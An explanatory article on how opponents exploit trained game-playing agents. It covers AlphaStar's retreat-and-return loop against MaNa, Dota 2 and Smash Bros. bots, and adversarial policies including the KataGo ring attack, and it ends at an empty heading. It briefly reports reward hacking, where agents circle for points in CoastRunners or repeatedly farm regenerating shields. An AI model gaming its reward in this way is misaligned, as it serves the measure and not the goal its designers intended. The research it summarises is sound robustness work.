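# How opponents trap trained game-playing agents in repetitive loops, and whether randomness helps

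## What does it mean for a game-playing agent to be exploitable?

A program playing a strategy game sends its army to attack, turns the whole army back when a few enemy units appear at its base, and sends it out again once they leave. The enemy units keep returning, so the army keeps turning back and never reaches its target.

An agent is exploitable when some opponent can do better against it than perfect play by the agent would allow. Synced's news report *GG! DeepMind Struts Its StarCraft Strength; Humans Strike Back* (2019) describes a game in which the professional StarCraft II player Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz kept luring back the army of DeepMind's agent, AlphaStar, until he won. Most of the terms for describing such weaknesses come from game theory, and a coin game is enough to introduce them.

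### Policies, self-play and best responses

Here, an agent is a program that observes a game and chooses actions in it. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, which is usually a neural network in agents trained by machine learning. A deterministic policy always gives the same action for the same input, while a stochastic policy assigns probabilities to the available actions and draws one of them. Game theorists call this a mixed strategy.

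A deterministic policy does not have to repeat the same move. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Lanctot, Schultz and colleagues, 2023) studies 43 hand-written programs that play rock-paper-scissors a thousand times in a row. One rotates through rock, paper and scissors in that order. Another follows a fixed sequence based on the digits of pi, which looks random unless the opponent recognises it and can therefore predict every move.

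Many game-playing agents learn by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error in which the program adjusts its policy to increase a numerical reward. In self-play, the agent trains against copies or earlier versions of itself. This gives it a steady supply of opponents near its own level, but also limits the tactics it encounters. Korzekwa (2019) notes in *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* that, in this phase of training, AlphaStar encountered only tactics that another agent in training happened to use.

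A best response is the strategy that does best against one fixed opponent. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no player gains by changing strategy alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, where one player's gain is the other's loss, every equilibrium gives the same average payoff, called the value of the game. *Anticipatory Fictitious Play* (2022) defines the exploitability of a strategy as the difference between the value of the game and the strategy's worst-case payoff, which is its payoff against a best response. A strategy with zero exploitability therefore averages at least the value of the game, even against an opponent who knows it completely.

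### Matching pennies

In matching pennies, two players called Even and Odd each secretly turn a coin to heads or tails and then reveal it. Even wins a penny from Odd if the coins match and loses a penny to Odd if they differ.

Suppose Even shows heads with probability p. If Odd always shows tails, Odd wins a penny with probability p and loses one with probability 1 − p, for an average of p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 a round. If Odd always shows heads, the average is 1 − 2p. Odd can choose the strategy with the larger average, and mixing the strategies gives an average between the two. Even therefore loses an average of |2p − 1| a round to a best response.

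| Even's chance of heads (p) | Odd's best reply | Even's average loss per round | Average loss over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | always heads | 0.4 | 40 |
| 0.5 | any | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | always tails | 0.2 | 20 |
| 1 | always tails | 1 | 100 |

The value of this game is zero, so the losses in the table are also Even's exploitability. The only Nash equilibrium has both players at p = 0.5. The losses are averages, and a small bias can go unnoticed for some time because of luck. Over 100 rounds at p = 0.6, Odd wins an average of 20 pennies, with a standard deviation of about 10.

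Playing at p = 0.5 also has a drawback, because it wins nothing, on average, from an opponent who shows heads every time, even though that opponent is as exploitable as a player can be.

The rock-paper-scissors programs behave in much the same way. Lanctot and colleagues trained a neural network to predict each program's next move, and separately measured how much the program lost to its most damaging opponent in the set. The network correctly predicted every move of a program that always plays rock, and a player of that kind lost all 1,000 rounds to its most damaging opponent. Uniformly random play lost about 9 points in 1,000 rounds on the same measure. Its true exploitability is zero, and the 9 points come mostly from picking the largest of many noisy averages.

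### Predictable and exploitable are different properties

In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, every action has a reply that beats it, so an opponent who knows the next move can always win. In other games, such as noughts and crosses, a predictable player can be unbeatable. A program that plays noughts and crosses perfectly from a fixed table always makes the same move in the same position, but even an opponent who has memorised the table cannot beat it, so the program's exploitability is zero.

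An agent can also be hard to predict and still be easy to exploit. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) reports how much three crude policies lose to a best response in a simplified form of two-player no-limit Texas hold'em. A player who folds every hand loses 1.50 big blinds, one who always calls loses 2.33, and one who chooses among the legal actions at random loses 8.80. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets, and each figure adds up the losses from both seats at the table. The random player is the hardest of the three to predict but by far the most exploitable, since many of its choices are bad poker.

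An agent that always brings its army home to meet a raid is predictable in the same sense as the noughts-and-crosses program. The habit does no harm if going home is the right response to every such raid. It becomes a weakness only if the opponent can take advantage of the army's certain return.

### Measuring exploitability in large games

Computing exact exploitability is infeasible for all but small games because it requires a pass through the whole tree of possible play. Timbers and colleagues give about 10¹⁶⁰ decision points for two-player no-limit hold'em and about 10¹⁷⁰ for Go. They instead trained an exploiter, an agent whose only purpose is to find and exploit another agent's weaknesses. Because the target's policy stays fixed, the exploiter can treat the target as part of its environment and learn by ordinary reinforcement learning. The exploiter's winnings give a lower bound on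 the target's exploitability, since a better exploiter might win more.

Their chess results show how loose that bound can be. The target was their own re-implementation of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learns board games by self-play. The exploiter beat an early version of the target but failed against versions with at least twice as much training. With search, the target could beat Stockfish, a chess program with adjustable strength, only up to level 5. Much stronger chess programs exist, so there were almost certainly ways to beat the target that the exploiter did not find. Timbers and colleagues suspected that the exploiter never won a first game to learn from.

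The rock-paper-scissors study shows a similar gap. On average, the most damaging opponent already in the set took 316 points from a program over 1,000 rounds, while the best of several opponents trained to exploit it took 420. Claims of low exploitability therefore depend on which opponents the agent has faced. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), the announcement of the StarCraft agent, describes the mixture of agents selected after training as the "least exploitable set" of competitors. That claim applies only to opponents in the training pool, which does not include human professionals.

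Exploitability also doesn't distinguish one kind of weakness from another. Timbers and colleagues point out that a strong chess agent that loses to one clever line of play has the same exploitability as an agent that always resigns, because a best response beats both every time. They suggest also measuring how much training an exploiter needs before it starts to win, which easily separates the two agents.

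### What an opponent needs for a trap

Some weaknesses lose a game immediately, while others do little damage each time and matter only because the opponent can use them repeatedly. The second kind produces a behavioural loop, which is a sequence of situations and responses that repeats within one game without progress for the agent. In the StarCraft example, a retreat-and-return cycle, the agent breaks off its plan to answer a threat, resumes the plan when the threat withdraws, and then has to turn back again.

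To set such a trap, the opponent needs three things:

- It can restore the triggering situation cheaply. A raiding party that escapes intact can come back at once, whereas the opponent has to pay to replace one that dies.
- The agent answers the situation the same way each time. The situations need not be identical, only close enough to produce the same answer.
- Each round costs the agent more than it costs the opponent, whether in time, material or position.

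If the agent loses a and the opponent loses c in each round, the opponent gains n(a − c) on the agent over n rounds. A loss too small to matter in one round can therefore decide the game after ten. *A Comparison of Self-Play Algorithms Under a Generalized Framework* (2020) relies on this effect in its experiments, which use ten linked rounds of rock-paper-scissors instead of one, on the grounds that repetition introduces exploitability and more repetitions introduce more of it.

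The trap fails if any of these conditions fails. If the situation is hard to restore, the opponent succeeds once and has to stop. If both sides lose equally from each round, neither gains an advantage from the loop. If the agent varies its answer, the opponent can't rely on it, although this helps the agent only if its other answers are not even worse. Human experts usually break the loop by varying their answer. Korzekwa notes that professional StarCraft players don't win matches by making their opponents repeat the same obvious mistake.

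The harm a loop does to an agent is the gap between the agent's result and the best result it could still have achieved. Some loops are forced, so that gap can be zero. In chess, a losing player can sometimes force a draw by repetition by checking the enemy king on every move. The player who was winning gives the same kind of response each time and loses the win, but has no better move, so any mistake came earlier in the game. The StarCraft case is different if the agent could have done better by leaving part of its army at home or pressing on with the attack.

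### Other patterns that look like loops

An agent can make the same mistake in many separate games without ever entering a behavioural loop. The exploiter that struggled at chess was highly effective against a Go agent of the same design. It steered each game towards an almost full board on which both players passed, which ends a game of Go, and the computer's scoring rules then gave it the win. The Go agent predicted its own victory until the end. Human players would have removed the stones that could not escape capture and counted most of these games as wins for the Go agent, so the weakness lies partly in the mismatch between its play and the scoring rules. The exploiter could repeat the trick across games, but the Go agent made the fatal pass only once in each. An agent that keeps no memory between games cannot notice this pattern. A behavioural loop repeats within a single game, so an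 agent that can use the earlier rounds as evidence could notice it.

Strategy cycling happens during training, not during play. Each new strategy beats the last one, and eventually an old strategy becomes good again. This can happen in non-transitive games, where A can beat B and B can beat C while A does not beat C. If an agent trained by self-play always plays rock, its successor learns paper, the next learns scissors, and the one after that returns to rock. According to *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019), self-play treats a win over the latest version as progress against all the earlier ones, an assumption that fails in these games. The paper lists poker and StarCraft among the games where such cycles often arise. According to *DiffFP* (2025), self-play can in principle reach a Nash equilibrium if every step produces a true best response, but in practice it may cycle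 persistently instead.

Strategy cycling can leave an agent weak against a strategy that its earlier versions could beat. An opponent may or may not be able to trigger that weakness repeatedly within a game. A person watching a single match would not see the cycling.

Agents can also get stuck in loops without an opponent, because the loop earns reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The agent circled a lagoon, hitting three targets each time they reappeared, and scored on average 20 per cent more than human players without having to finish the race. It was doing well by the only measure used in its training.

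When an agent gets into a repetitive loop against an enemy, either side may be causing it. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes StarCraft II agents that were rewarded for damaging enemy units, including the units' regenerating shields. The agents repeatedly shot down the shields and let them recover, even though they could have destroyed the units. These agents caused the loop themselves and collected reward from each repetition, whereas in a trap the opponent causes the loop and the agent does worse at what its training rewarded.

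## How did a professional player trap AlphaStar in a retreat-and-return cycle?

On 24 January 2019 DeepMind presented AlphaStar in a live broadcast from London. The programme mostly showed recorded games that AlphaStar had won the month before. The last game was played live, and MaNa won it after drawing AlphaStar's army back across the map several times.

StarCraft II is a strategy game in which both players act continuously instead of taking turns. Each player starts with a base and a few workers, who gather resources they use to produce more workers, buildings and soldiers. Players see only what is near their own units and buildings, so they must scout to find out what their opponent is doing. Each player chooses one of three factions. AlphaStar had learned only Protoss, and played only against other Protoss players on a single map.

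In The Escapist's *Human Ingenuity Beats AI’s Machine Precision*, the games critic Shamus Young explains the main trade-off, which is between soldiers and workers. In his simplified figures, either one costs 50 units of money, and a worker brings in 40 a minute. A worker therefore pays for itself in 75 seconds, whereas a soldier earns nothing and is worth buying only if it wins something or prevents a loss. Players often send a few units to raid the enemy's base, which they call harassment. The raid does some damage, but its main purpose is to distract the opponent and make them spend money on defence.

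### The ten earlier wins

AlphaStar beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch 5–0 on 12 December 2018 and MaNa 5–0 a week later. TLO does not normally play the Protoss faction, but Synced reports that he prepared with about a hundred games as Protoss. MaNa specializes in Protoss, and Vice's *DeepMind’s ‘StarCraft’ Victory Was as Worrying as It Was Impressive* reports that one rating site placed him 12th among the world's Protoss players and 38th overall.

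Neither man played the same agent twice. DeepMind had trained a large group of agents against each other, called a league, and drew an agent for each game at random from the league's Nash distribution, an equilibrium mixture of its agents. The draw made it hard for a human to prepare for the next game, but it had no effect within a game. A single agent played from start to finish, so a player who found a weakness early could keep exploiting it.

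The ten wins are also weak evidence that the earlier agents could handle raids, because AlphaStar may have won by controlling its soldiers faster than a person can. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions a minute against MaNa's 390, and credited its success to better decisions. Korzekwa looked at peak rates instead, and found that in every win over MaNa, AlphaStar reached nearly 500 actions a minute or more over five seconds of combat, with no wasted clicks. In 15 games between human professionals, the peaks during combat were mostly between 200 and 350.

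The fourth game against MaNa shows what this speed could do. AlphaStar had built large numbers of stalkers, which are mobile soldiers. MaNa had about eight immortals, heavy units that normally beat stalkers. AlphaStar split its stalkers into groups, attacked from three sides at once, teleported damaged stalkers out of danger one by one, and destroyed MaNa's army. An agent that can win such battles may never suffer for handling a raid badly.

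### The live game

For the live game, DeepMind used a new prototype that it had trained for seven days. The ten earlier agents could always see everything in view of their own units, anywhere on the map. The prototype had to move a camera around the map as a human player does, and could see and act only within the area on screen.

AlphaStar started strongly and then blundered, according to PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is one of the world's best StarCraft 2 Protoss*. A reader who had watched the replay gave more detail in the comments on a report by the esports site Team Liquid, *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration* (2019). In this reader's view, AlphaStar had a much higher income and a more valuable army after an early raid on MaNa, and was close to winning.

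AlphaStar then sent its army, mostly stalkers, towards MaNa's base. According to The Escapist, the game continued like this:

1. MaNa flew a couple of units into the middle of AlphaStar's base.
2. AlphaStar turned its entire army around and marched it home.
3. As soon as the army arrived, MaNa flew his units away.
4. AlphaStar's army set out across the map again.
5. Once it had left, MaNa returned with the same units.

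None of these accounts gives timings or the number of repetitions. Young writes that AlphaStar fell for the trick "again and again", and Synced uses the phrase "over and over again". DeepMind released the replay, so a viewer could count the repetitions.

The accounts also differ on the raiding party. Synced says that MaNa used stalkers, while commenters on the Team Liquid report describe immortals carried in a warp prism, a flying transport. Synced may have misunderstood match commentator Dan "Artosis" Stemkoski, whose remark about stalkers "continually coming back and forth" fits the marches of AlphaStar's own army of stalkers. The transport also fits Young's account better, since stalkers cannot fly.

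Artosis also mentioned an observer, an invisible scout that was following AlphaStar's army. The observer let MaNa see when the army had left its base and when it was about to return.

MaNa meanwhile built up a large force of immortals and attacked, and AlphaStar's defence was disorganised. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI who was taking notes in an online discussion during the broadcast, thought that a whole group of AlphaStar's units had gone past MaNa's army without doing anything. Another participant recalled the commentators asking where AlphaStar's units were. The reader who had watched the replay also found AlphaStar indecisive at this stage.

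### How much did the raids matter?

MaNa lost very little in each raid because he kept the transport and the units it carried. AlphaStar lost time walking its army back and forth, and so missed its chance to attack while it was ahead.

AlphaStar could also have used the extra time, but the delay favoured MaNa because he was building the right units to beat stalkers while AlphaStar kept relying on stalkers. MaNa said afterwards that the agents' worst habit was their reluctance to move on from basic units, and that this had failed them in the live game. The Team Liquid report attributes his win to careful scouting and the immortals and does not mention the raids. According to one participant's second-hand claim in the discussion attached to *AlphaStar AI goes 10-1 against human pros in demonstration*, MaNa denied in a video that the immortal drop had won him the game.

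Both accounts can be true. The raids delayed an attack that might have ended the game, and the immortals won the battle that came later. The raids alone would probably not have been enough to win against an agent that used the extra time as well as MaNa did.

AlphaStar had better options than bringing everyone home. Young lists four of them:

- leave a handful of units at home
- build fixed defences
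- build one or two flying units to destroy the raiding party
- ignore the raid and carry on with the attack

The first three would have inflicted losses on the raiding force or prevented it from returning. The fourth would have accepted some damage at home for a chance to win outright. Young, a spectator, thought AlphaStar would have been fine, but nobody replayed the game from that point to check.

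AlphaStar also seems to have missed a chance to end the raids. According to the same reader, it had the transport cornered at one point but did not split its stalkers to trap it. During the raids it had also ordered a second oracle, a flying unit that was no use against the transport because it can attack only ground targets.

### Three explanations for the loss

Korzekwa, writing for the research group AI Impacts, considered three possible reasons for the loss. The agent may have struggled with the camera, it may have had too little training, or the agents may have had obvious weaknesses all along that MaNa had now learned to exploit. He suspected that the first two mattered most, but found the third hard to dismiss.

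Much of the press coverage pointed to the camera change. Rock Paper Shotgun's *Google DeepMind AI beats StarCraft 2 pros 10-1* stressed that AlphaStar lost when it could no longer zoom out to see more of the map than its opponent. Korzekwa observed that the prototype seemed worse at dealing with events on opposite sides of the map and less likely to divide its forces. An agent that sees one screen at a time has to use actions to switch between two groups and remember what is happening out of view. Keeping the army together may have been the easiest way to cope.

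The three-sided attack in the earlier game gives this explanation only limited support. It shows that an agent with a view of the whole map could easily split its army to surround an enemy, but not that it could leave a guard at home, which is a different skill. The prototype also noticed and reacted to each raid, but it sent too much of its army.

DeepMind's measurements suggest that the camera made little difference to overall strength. DeepMind trained two new agents against the league, one with the camera and one without. The camera agent was almost as strong as the other and scored above 7,000 on DeepMind's internal leaderboard, which estimated the rating StarCraft II gives human players. However, the score reflects only games against other AlphaStar agents, and few of those may have raided as MaNa did.

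The prototype trained for 7 days, half as long as the league that produced the earlier agents. GamesBeat's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI sweeps StarCraft II pros in head-to-head match* reports a larger gap in accumulated play, with about 20 years for the prototype and 200 for the earlier agents. The 200 years is the most that any agent in the league played, so the typical gap was probably smaller.

Korzekwa tried to estimate how much the missing week of training mattered. The prototype had about as much training as the agents that played TLO. Using DeepMind's chart of the league, he calculated that the TLO agents lost 94 per cent of their training games against the agents that later beat MaNa. An extra week could evidently make an agent much stronger.

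The comparison is indirect because the agents he counted did not include the prototype. The prototype may also have had an advantage in training, because DeepMind trained it against an existing league, while the agents that played TLO had developed alongside the league. DeepMind estimated a rating of roughly 7,000 or more for the agents that beat MaNa. If the prototype was near that level, as the Team Liquid report states, the 94 per cent figure exaggerates its disadvantage.

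Even a large difference in strength would not show that more training fixes this weakness, because an agent can get much better at beating other agents and still respond to a raid in the same way.

TLO said after the matches that the agents he and MaNa had seen would often pull back a large part of their army to deal with a small amount of harassment. He was describing a general habit, which suggests the weakness was present before the live game. But his remark also covered the live game, so it is not independent evidence about the earlier ones.

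The league did contain some raids. DeepMind mentions a strategy in which an agent sacrificed two oracles to disrupt the enemy's workers. But the agents may never have met a raiding party that escapes and comes back every time the army leaves. Korzekwa points out that, without seeing the training games, it is hard to know whether any agent had used MaNa's tactic. The earlier agents might have fallen for it as well.

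In the rematch, MaNa also had the advantage of knowing something about AlphaStar's habits from their five games in December, while the agent had learned nothing about him from those games.

One game is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, because the camera, the amount of training and MaNa's experience all changed at once, and any of them could have been enough to cause the loss. David Silver, who co-led the project, also said he could not be sure whether the camera, the shorter training or the different training opponents were to blame. The loss alone is weak evidence, since an agent good enough to beat MaNa in seven games out of ten would still lose the other three. The way AlphaStar lost is more informative, because it shows that the agent repeated a bad response when better ones were available, though not why it did so.

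It would have helped if MaNa had tried the same raids against the agents that beat him in December, and then against a camera agent with more training. DeepMind said it hoped to evaluate a fully trained camera agent, but the next public test also changed several other things.

### AlphaStar on the European ladder

In July 2019 DeepMind and Blizzard, the game's publisher, announced that an experimental version of AlphaStar would play on the European ladder, the online system that matches players of similar skill. It played anonymously against people who had agreed to take part. It used the in-game camera, and DeepMind said it had limited the agent's speed in consultation with professional players. In the games Korzekwa looked at, the agent's speed peaked at only about 380 actions a minute, and not during combat.

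Players soon began using replays to identify likely AlphaStar accounts. The clearest sign was that the player never used control groups, the keyboard shortcuts people use to select sets of units. Lowko, a Dutch player and commentator, became suspicious near the end of a game he was winning, when his opponent flew workers into his base to attack his units. The replay showed that his opponent had not used control groups.

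The replays players shared contained mistakes that skilled humans almost never make. Korzekwa reports that the suspected AlphaStar accounts blocked themselves into their own base with buildings, crowded their units into dangerous bottlenecks to reach a well-placed enemy, and failed to change tactics when their strategy was not working. He thought these mistakes resembled the weakness MaNa had exploited, and noted that programs playing much older games had the same kinds of flaws.

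These observations make it less likely that the live game was a fluke, because a different version of AlphaStar was still sticking to plans that had stopped working months later. The observations are weaker evidence about the cause, since this version also used a camera and Korzekwa did not know how long DeepMind had trained it. Players may also have been more likely to share games in which their opponent did something strange.

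The suspected accounts still won most of their games. Early on they won about 90 to 95 per cent and reached Grandmaster, the rank for the top 200 players in each region. Korzekwa estimated that they beat most other Grandmasters but would not have been favourites in a rematch with TLO.

DeepMind had added exploiters to the league (DeepMind, 2019) by the time it published its final results in *Nature* in October 2019. Smithsonian Magazine reported that AlphaStar ranked above 99.8 per cent of online players. PC Gamer's *DeepMind's AlphaStar AI is now a full-blown StarCraft 2 Grandmaster* reports that it reached Grandmaster with all three factions, using a camera and tighter limits on its speed. Jon Dodge, an AI researcher at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that he had not expected AI to become essentially superhuman at the game so quickly.

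A ladder rating measures an agent's average results against many opponents, most of whom do not know whom they are playing. It is much less useful for predicting how the agent would do against someone who has studied it and is looking for a weakness. MaNa had lost all five of his earlier games to AlphaStar before he found a weakness.

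## Which other trained agents have lost to one trick played again and again?

The closest recorded parallel to AlphaStar's retreat-and-return cycle came about seventeen months earlier, in August 2017, when visitors to a Dota 2 tournament beat an OpenAI bot by repeatedly leading its troops away. A Super Smash Bros. agent from the same year had a similar weakness. In most other documented cases, the trick works in game after game but only once in each, so the agent never enters a behavioural loop.

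### Luring away troops in Dota 2

In one-against-one Dota 2, each player controls a single hero. Each player's base also sends out groups of computer-controlled soldiers, called creeps, which march along a lane towards the enemy base and attack the towers defending it. A player wins by killing the enemy hero twice or destroying a tower.

OpenAI's Dota 2 bot learned mainly by self-play. *More on Dota 2* (OpenAI, 2017) lists its matches against professionals in the week of The International, the game's biggest tournament. The bot beat the top player Arteezy 10–0, the former world champion Dendi 2–0, and Sumail, a leading one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable.

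OpenAI also set up the bot at an event at the tournament and let people try to beat it by any means. They played more than 1,000 games and found three kinds of trick that worked. One of them resembles a loop:

1. The player went behind the bot's front line, to the place where its creeps appear.
2. The new creeps chased the player instead of marching down the lane.
3. The player did the same with the next groups, until dozens of creeps were following.
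4. The bot's tower eventually fell through attrition, presumably because too few creeps were left to protect it.

This trick was easy to repeat because the game kept supplying new creeps, and each new group followed the same fixed rules about whom to chase. The main difference from the AlphaStar case is that AlphaStar marched its own army home every time, whereas the Dota 2 bot did not control the creeps and failed to stop a player from taking them. OpenAI does not describe what the bot's hero did in the meantime, so it is unclear whether the bot repeated the same bad response or hardly responded at all.

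The other two tricks were ways to win quickly. Some players bought two items that made their hero much faster than the bot's, got an early first kill, and then needed only one more to win. Others killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five damaging spells in a short time. That took a lot of skill, and several strong players managed it, so it looks more like good play than a trap.

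The professional Pajkatt had already beaten an earlier version of the bot in one game out of three. He bought a healing item unusually early, baited the bot into a fight and healed. The bot was generally good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never faced an opponent who had that item so early. OpenAI added the item to the options available in training and expected similar changes to fix the other three tricks.

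Self-play also produced a baiting trick. Two days after Pajkatt's win, the newest bot was losing a lot of health at the start of each game. OpenAI first suspected a fault, but the bot was baiting its training opponents into attacking too aggressively. With further self-play, the bot learned to counter the trick. Training can therefore remove a weakness to bait when the training opponents happen to use that bait.

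OpenAI does not report how many of the 1,000 games people won or how often each trick succeeded.

### Crouching at the edge in Super Smash Bros.

Super Smash Bros. Melee is a fighting game in which players try to knock each other off a platform. Firoiu, Whitney and Tenenbaum (2017), in *Beating the World's Best at Super Smash Bros. with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent against old copies of itself for two weeks and took it to two major tournaments. It played ten people ranked between 16th and 70th and scored more knockouts than it suffered against each of them, for a total of 65 to 36.

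The agent knocked out the professional Gravy eight times, and he knocked it out five times. In Quartz's *A Super Smash Bros playing AI has taught itself how to stomp*, Gravy called it "godlike" and doubted that anyone could beat it. The agent was helped by having faster reflexes than a human and by playing with a single character on a single stage. The results also cover only professionals who agreed to play it.

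One player found that he could beat the agent by crouching at the edge of the stage. The agent did not attack and eventually fell off the other side. *Super Smash Bros. Melee A.I. Good Enough to Beat Some Pros* (Keefer, 2017) quotes an interview in which Firoiu described the same behaviour and added that the opponent had to crouch for a long time. Neither account gives the number of attempts.

Crouching could become a loop over a whole game, though a single long crouch is not one, because the situation hardly changes until the agent falls. A fighter who falls returns to the middle of the stage, and tournament games last until one side has scored four knockouts, so a patient player could crouch again after each of the agent's falls with almost no downside. Firoiu and colleagues do not say whether anyone won a full game this way.

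Their earlier experiments contain a clearer example of a repeatable trap, but there the trained agent set it. They trained agents against the game's built-in opponent, a program that follows hand-written rules. Agents that learned by estimating the value of each action consistently found the same trick. The agent moved to the edge of the stage and let the program start a two-attack sequence. The first attack hit and did a little damage, but the second missed, and the program's character fell to its death.

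In each round, the agent took a small amount of damage and the built-in program lost a life. The researchers had set no time limit on the game, so the agent could collect the reward any number of times. The agent learned little from the trick about playing people, though. Firoiu and colleagues thought that agents trained against the built-in program would not challenge even low-level competitive players.

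### Low kicks in Street Fighter

Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, measured how often an exploiter could beat agents trained with six different methods in Street Fighter II, another fighting game. One method trained an agent only against the game's built-in opponent, and two trained a pair of agents against each other's latest versions. The other three, including league training, the method behind AlphaStar, used a growing population of past opponents.

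Ding took the highest-rated agents from each two-player method and trained a new exploiter against each one until the exploiter's results stopped improving. The table gives the exploiter's average win rate over three training runs. Each method has two results because agents trained separately for the left and right sides of the screen.

| How the target trained | Exploiter's wins against left-side target | Exploiter's wins against right-side target |
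|---|---|---|
| Built-in opponent only | 99% | 99% |
| Latest opponent only | 96% | 91% |
| Latest opponent, with one side learning more slowly | 96% | 90% |
| All past opponents, equally often | 100% | 95% |
| Past opponents, in an equilibrium mixture | 97% | 88% |
| League training | 94% | 94% |

The two players have the same character and the same moves, so perfect play would hold any opponent to an even score, but the exploiter did far better against every target. Many of the methods differ by only a few percentage points, and results varied by up to five points between runs, so the table does not reliably rank them. League training used about 14 times as many training steps as the simplest two-player method, and its agents still lost 94 per cent of the time.

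These agents were much weaker than AlphaStar. The game's built-in opponent could beat most of the agents in the comparison, and on the right side it had a higher rating than the best agent from any method. So an exploiter could have won just by learning to play better. The win rates do not show whether it relied on one trick or many, or whether it trapped the target in a loop.

In the human tests, the agents could defend themselves when a person attacked, but people still beat them "rather consistently" by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moments. Each kick takes away only part of the opponent's health, so a player has to land several to win. This is therefore probably a behavioural loop, but Ding does not report how the agents responded to successive kicks, or how many people and games the tests involved.

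### Winning without standing up

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, studied simulated robots playing simple sports against each other. Other researchers had trained the robots by self-play for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. Gleave and colleagues trained an exploiter against each target for 20 million steps, less than 3 per cent as long, and called the resulting strategies adversarial policies.

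In one game, a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. A normal blocker beat the runner in 47 per cent of games. A blocker trained to exploit the runner won 86 per cent without ever standing up. It fell to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner usually fell over too, without being touched. MIT Technology Review's *Reinforcement-learning AIs are vulnerable to a new kind of attack* describes a similar scene in a penalty shootout, where the goalkeeper dropped to the ground and wiggled its legs, and the striker danced sideways and fell over.

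To find out why this worked, Gleave and colleagues hid the exploiter from the runner by replacing the exploiter's position in the runner's observations with a fixed, typical one. The runner then won 99 per cent of games. Hiding a normal blocker instead raised the blocker's win rate from 47 to 78 per cent. The exploiter had therefore been winning because of what the runner saw it do.

In most cases, the exploiter had to find particular positions that disrupted its target, because strange behaviour alone was not enough. Opponents that lay still or moved at random won less than 1 per cent of games in the running and sumo events, although they won 30 to 50 per cent in some of the penalty shootouts.

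The method was also less successful in sumo, where a wrestler loses by falling over. The exploiter learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. In 88 per cent of games, one target fell over while trying to tackle it. Against two other targets, the exploiter won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than the best ordinary opponents did.

Extra training for the runner cut the original exploiter's win rate to about 10 per cent. Gleave and colleagues then trained a new exploiter against the improved runner. It won at least as often as the first one had, but by lying on the ground and tripping the runner up.

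Later work suggests that trained agents are more vulnerable than the original attacks showed. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues estimated when the target was paying most attention to its opponent, and trained the exploiter to change the target's actions as much as possible at those moments. This raised the exploiter's average win rate from 50 to 60 per cent in the simulated sports, and from 90 to 100 per cent in the video game Pong.

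In the simulated sports, an opponent can exploit the same mistake in game after game, but this is not a behavioural loop, because each game is a single run, kick or bout and the next one starts afresh. The target agent samples its actions from a probability distribution, so such a trick can work even when the agent does not always make the same move.

### A ring of stones in Go

Many of the agents in these cases were weaker than the best human players, but KataGo, a Go program that learned by self-play, is far stronger. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) chose it for *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* because it was the strongest publicly available Go program, and they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

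Go players take turns placing stones on a grid. They try to surround territory, and can capture a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it. KataGo uses a neural network to suggest moves and estimate who is winning, then searches possible continuations before choosing a move. Researchers measure the amount of search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program considers.

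The first exploiter won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo without search by getting it to pass too early, the same kind of trick that the Go exploiter of Timbers and colleagues used. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, and the exploiter lost all of its next 1,000 games.

A second exploiter, trained against the modified program, found a different weakness. It led KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group of stones, then gradually surrounded and captured it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at more than 99 per cent for most of the game. It often detected the danger only one move before the capture, when it was too late.

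The exploiter also beat the original KataGo, without the rule about passing:

| KataGo's search per move | Games | Exploiter's wins |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | 50 | 72% |

Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo at 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. At 10 million visits, a move would take over an hour on high-end consumer hardware. More search clearly helped but did not remove the weakness. The last two rows are based on only 50 games each, so the difference between them could be due to chance.

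The exploiter played Go badly enough to lose to human amateurs, who would have had no chance against KataGo in a normal game. Training it still took about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo, but the attack was much easier to use once it had been found. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert among the researchers, studied the exploiter's games and learned to carry out the attack without a computer's help. He won more than 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server.

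Pelrine won even after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost certainly beat anyone. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each searched 100,000 visits per move. Others have since used the same attack against several more Go programs.

People who understood the attack could adapt it to a new opponent better than the exploiter could. Without further training, the exploiter won only 6.1 per cent of games against Leela Zero and 3.5 per cent against a third program, ELF OpenGo. It planned its moves as if its opponent would play like KataGo, so it often mispredicted the other programs' moves.

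Go players and researchers call this the cyclic attack because the stones of the captured group form a closed ring. Nothing has to repeat during the game: KataGo makes a series of moves that leave the ring in danger, loses it once, and cannot recover. The name is also unrelated to strategy cycling, which happens during training.

An attacker can make KataGo repeat the mistake in game after game, and the mistake has proved hard to remove. KataGo's developer added examples of the attack to its training, but *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that a later version of the attack still won 56 per cent of games against a retrained KataGo at 65,536 visits.

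### Who counts the failed attempts?

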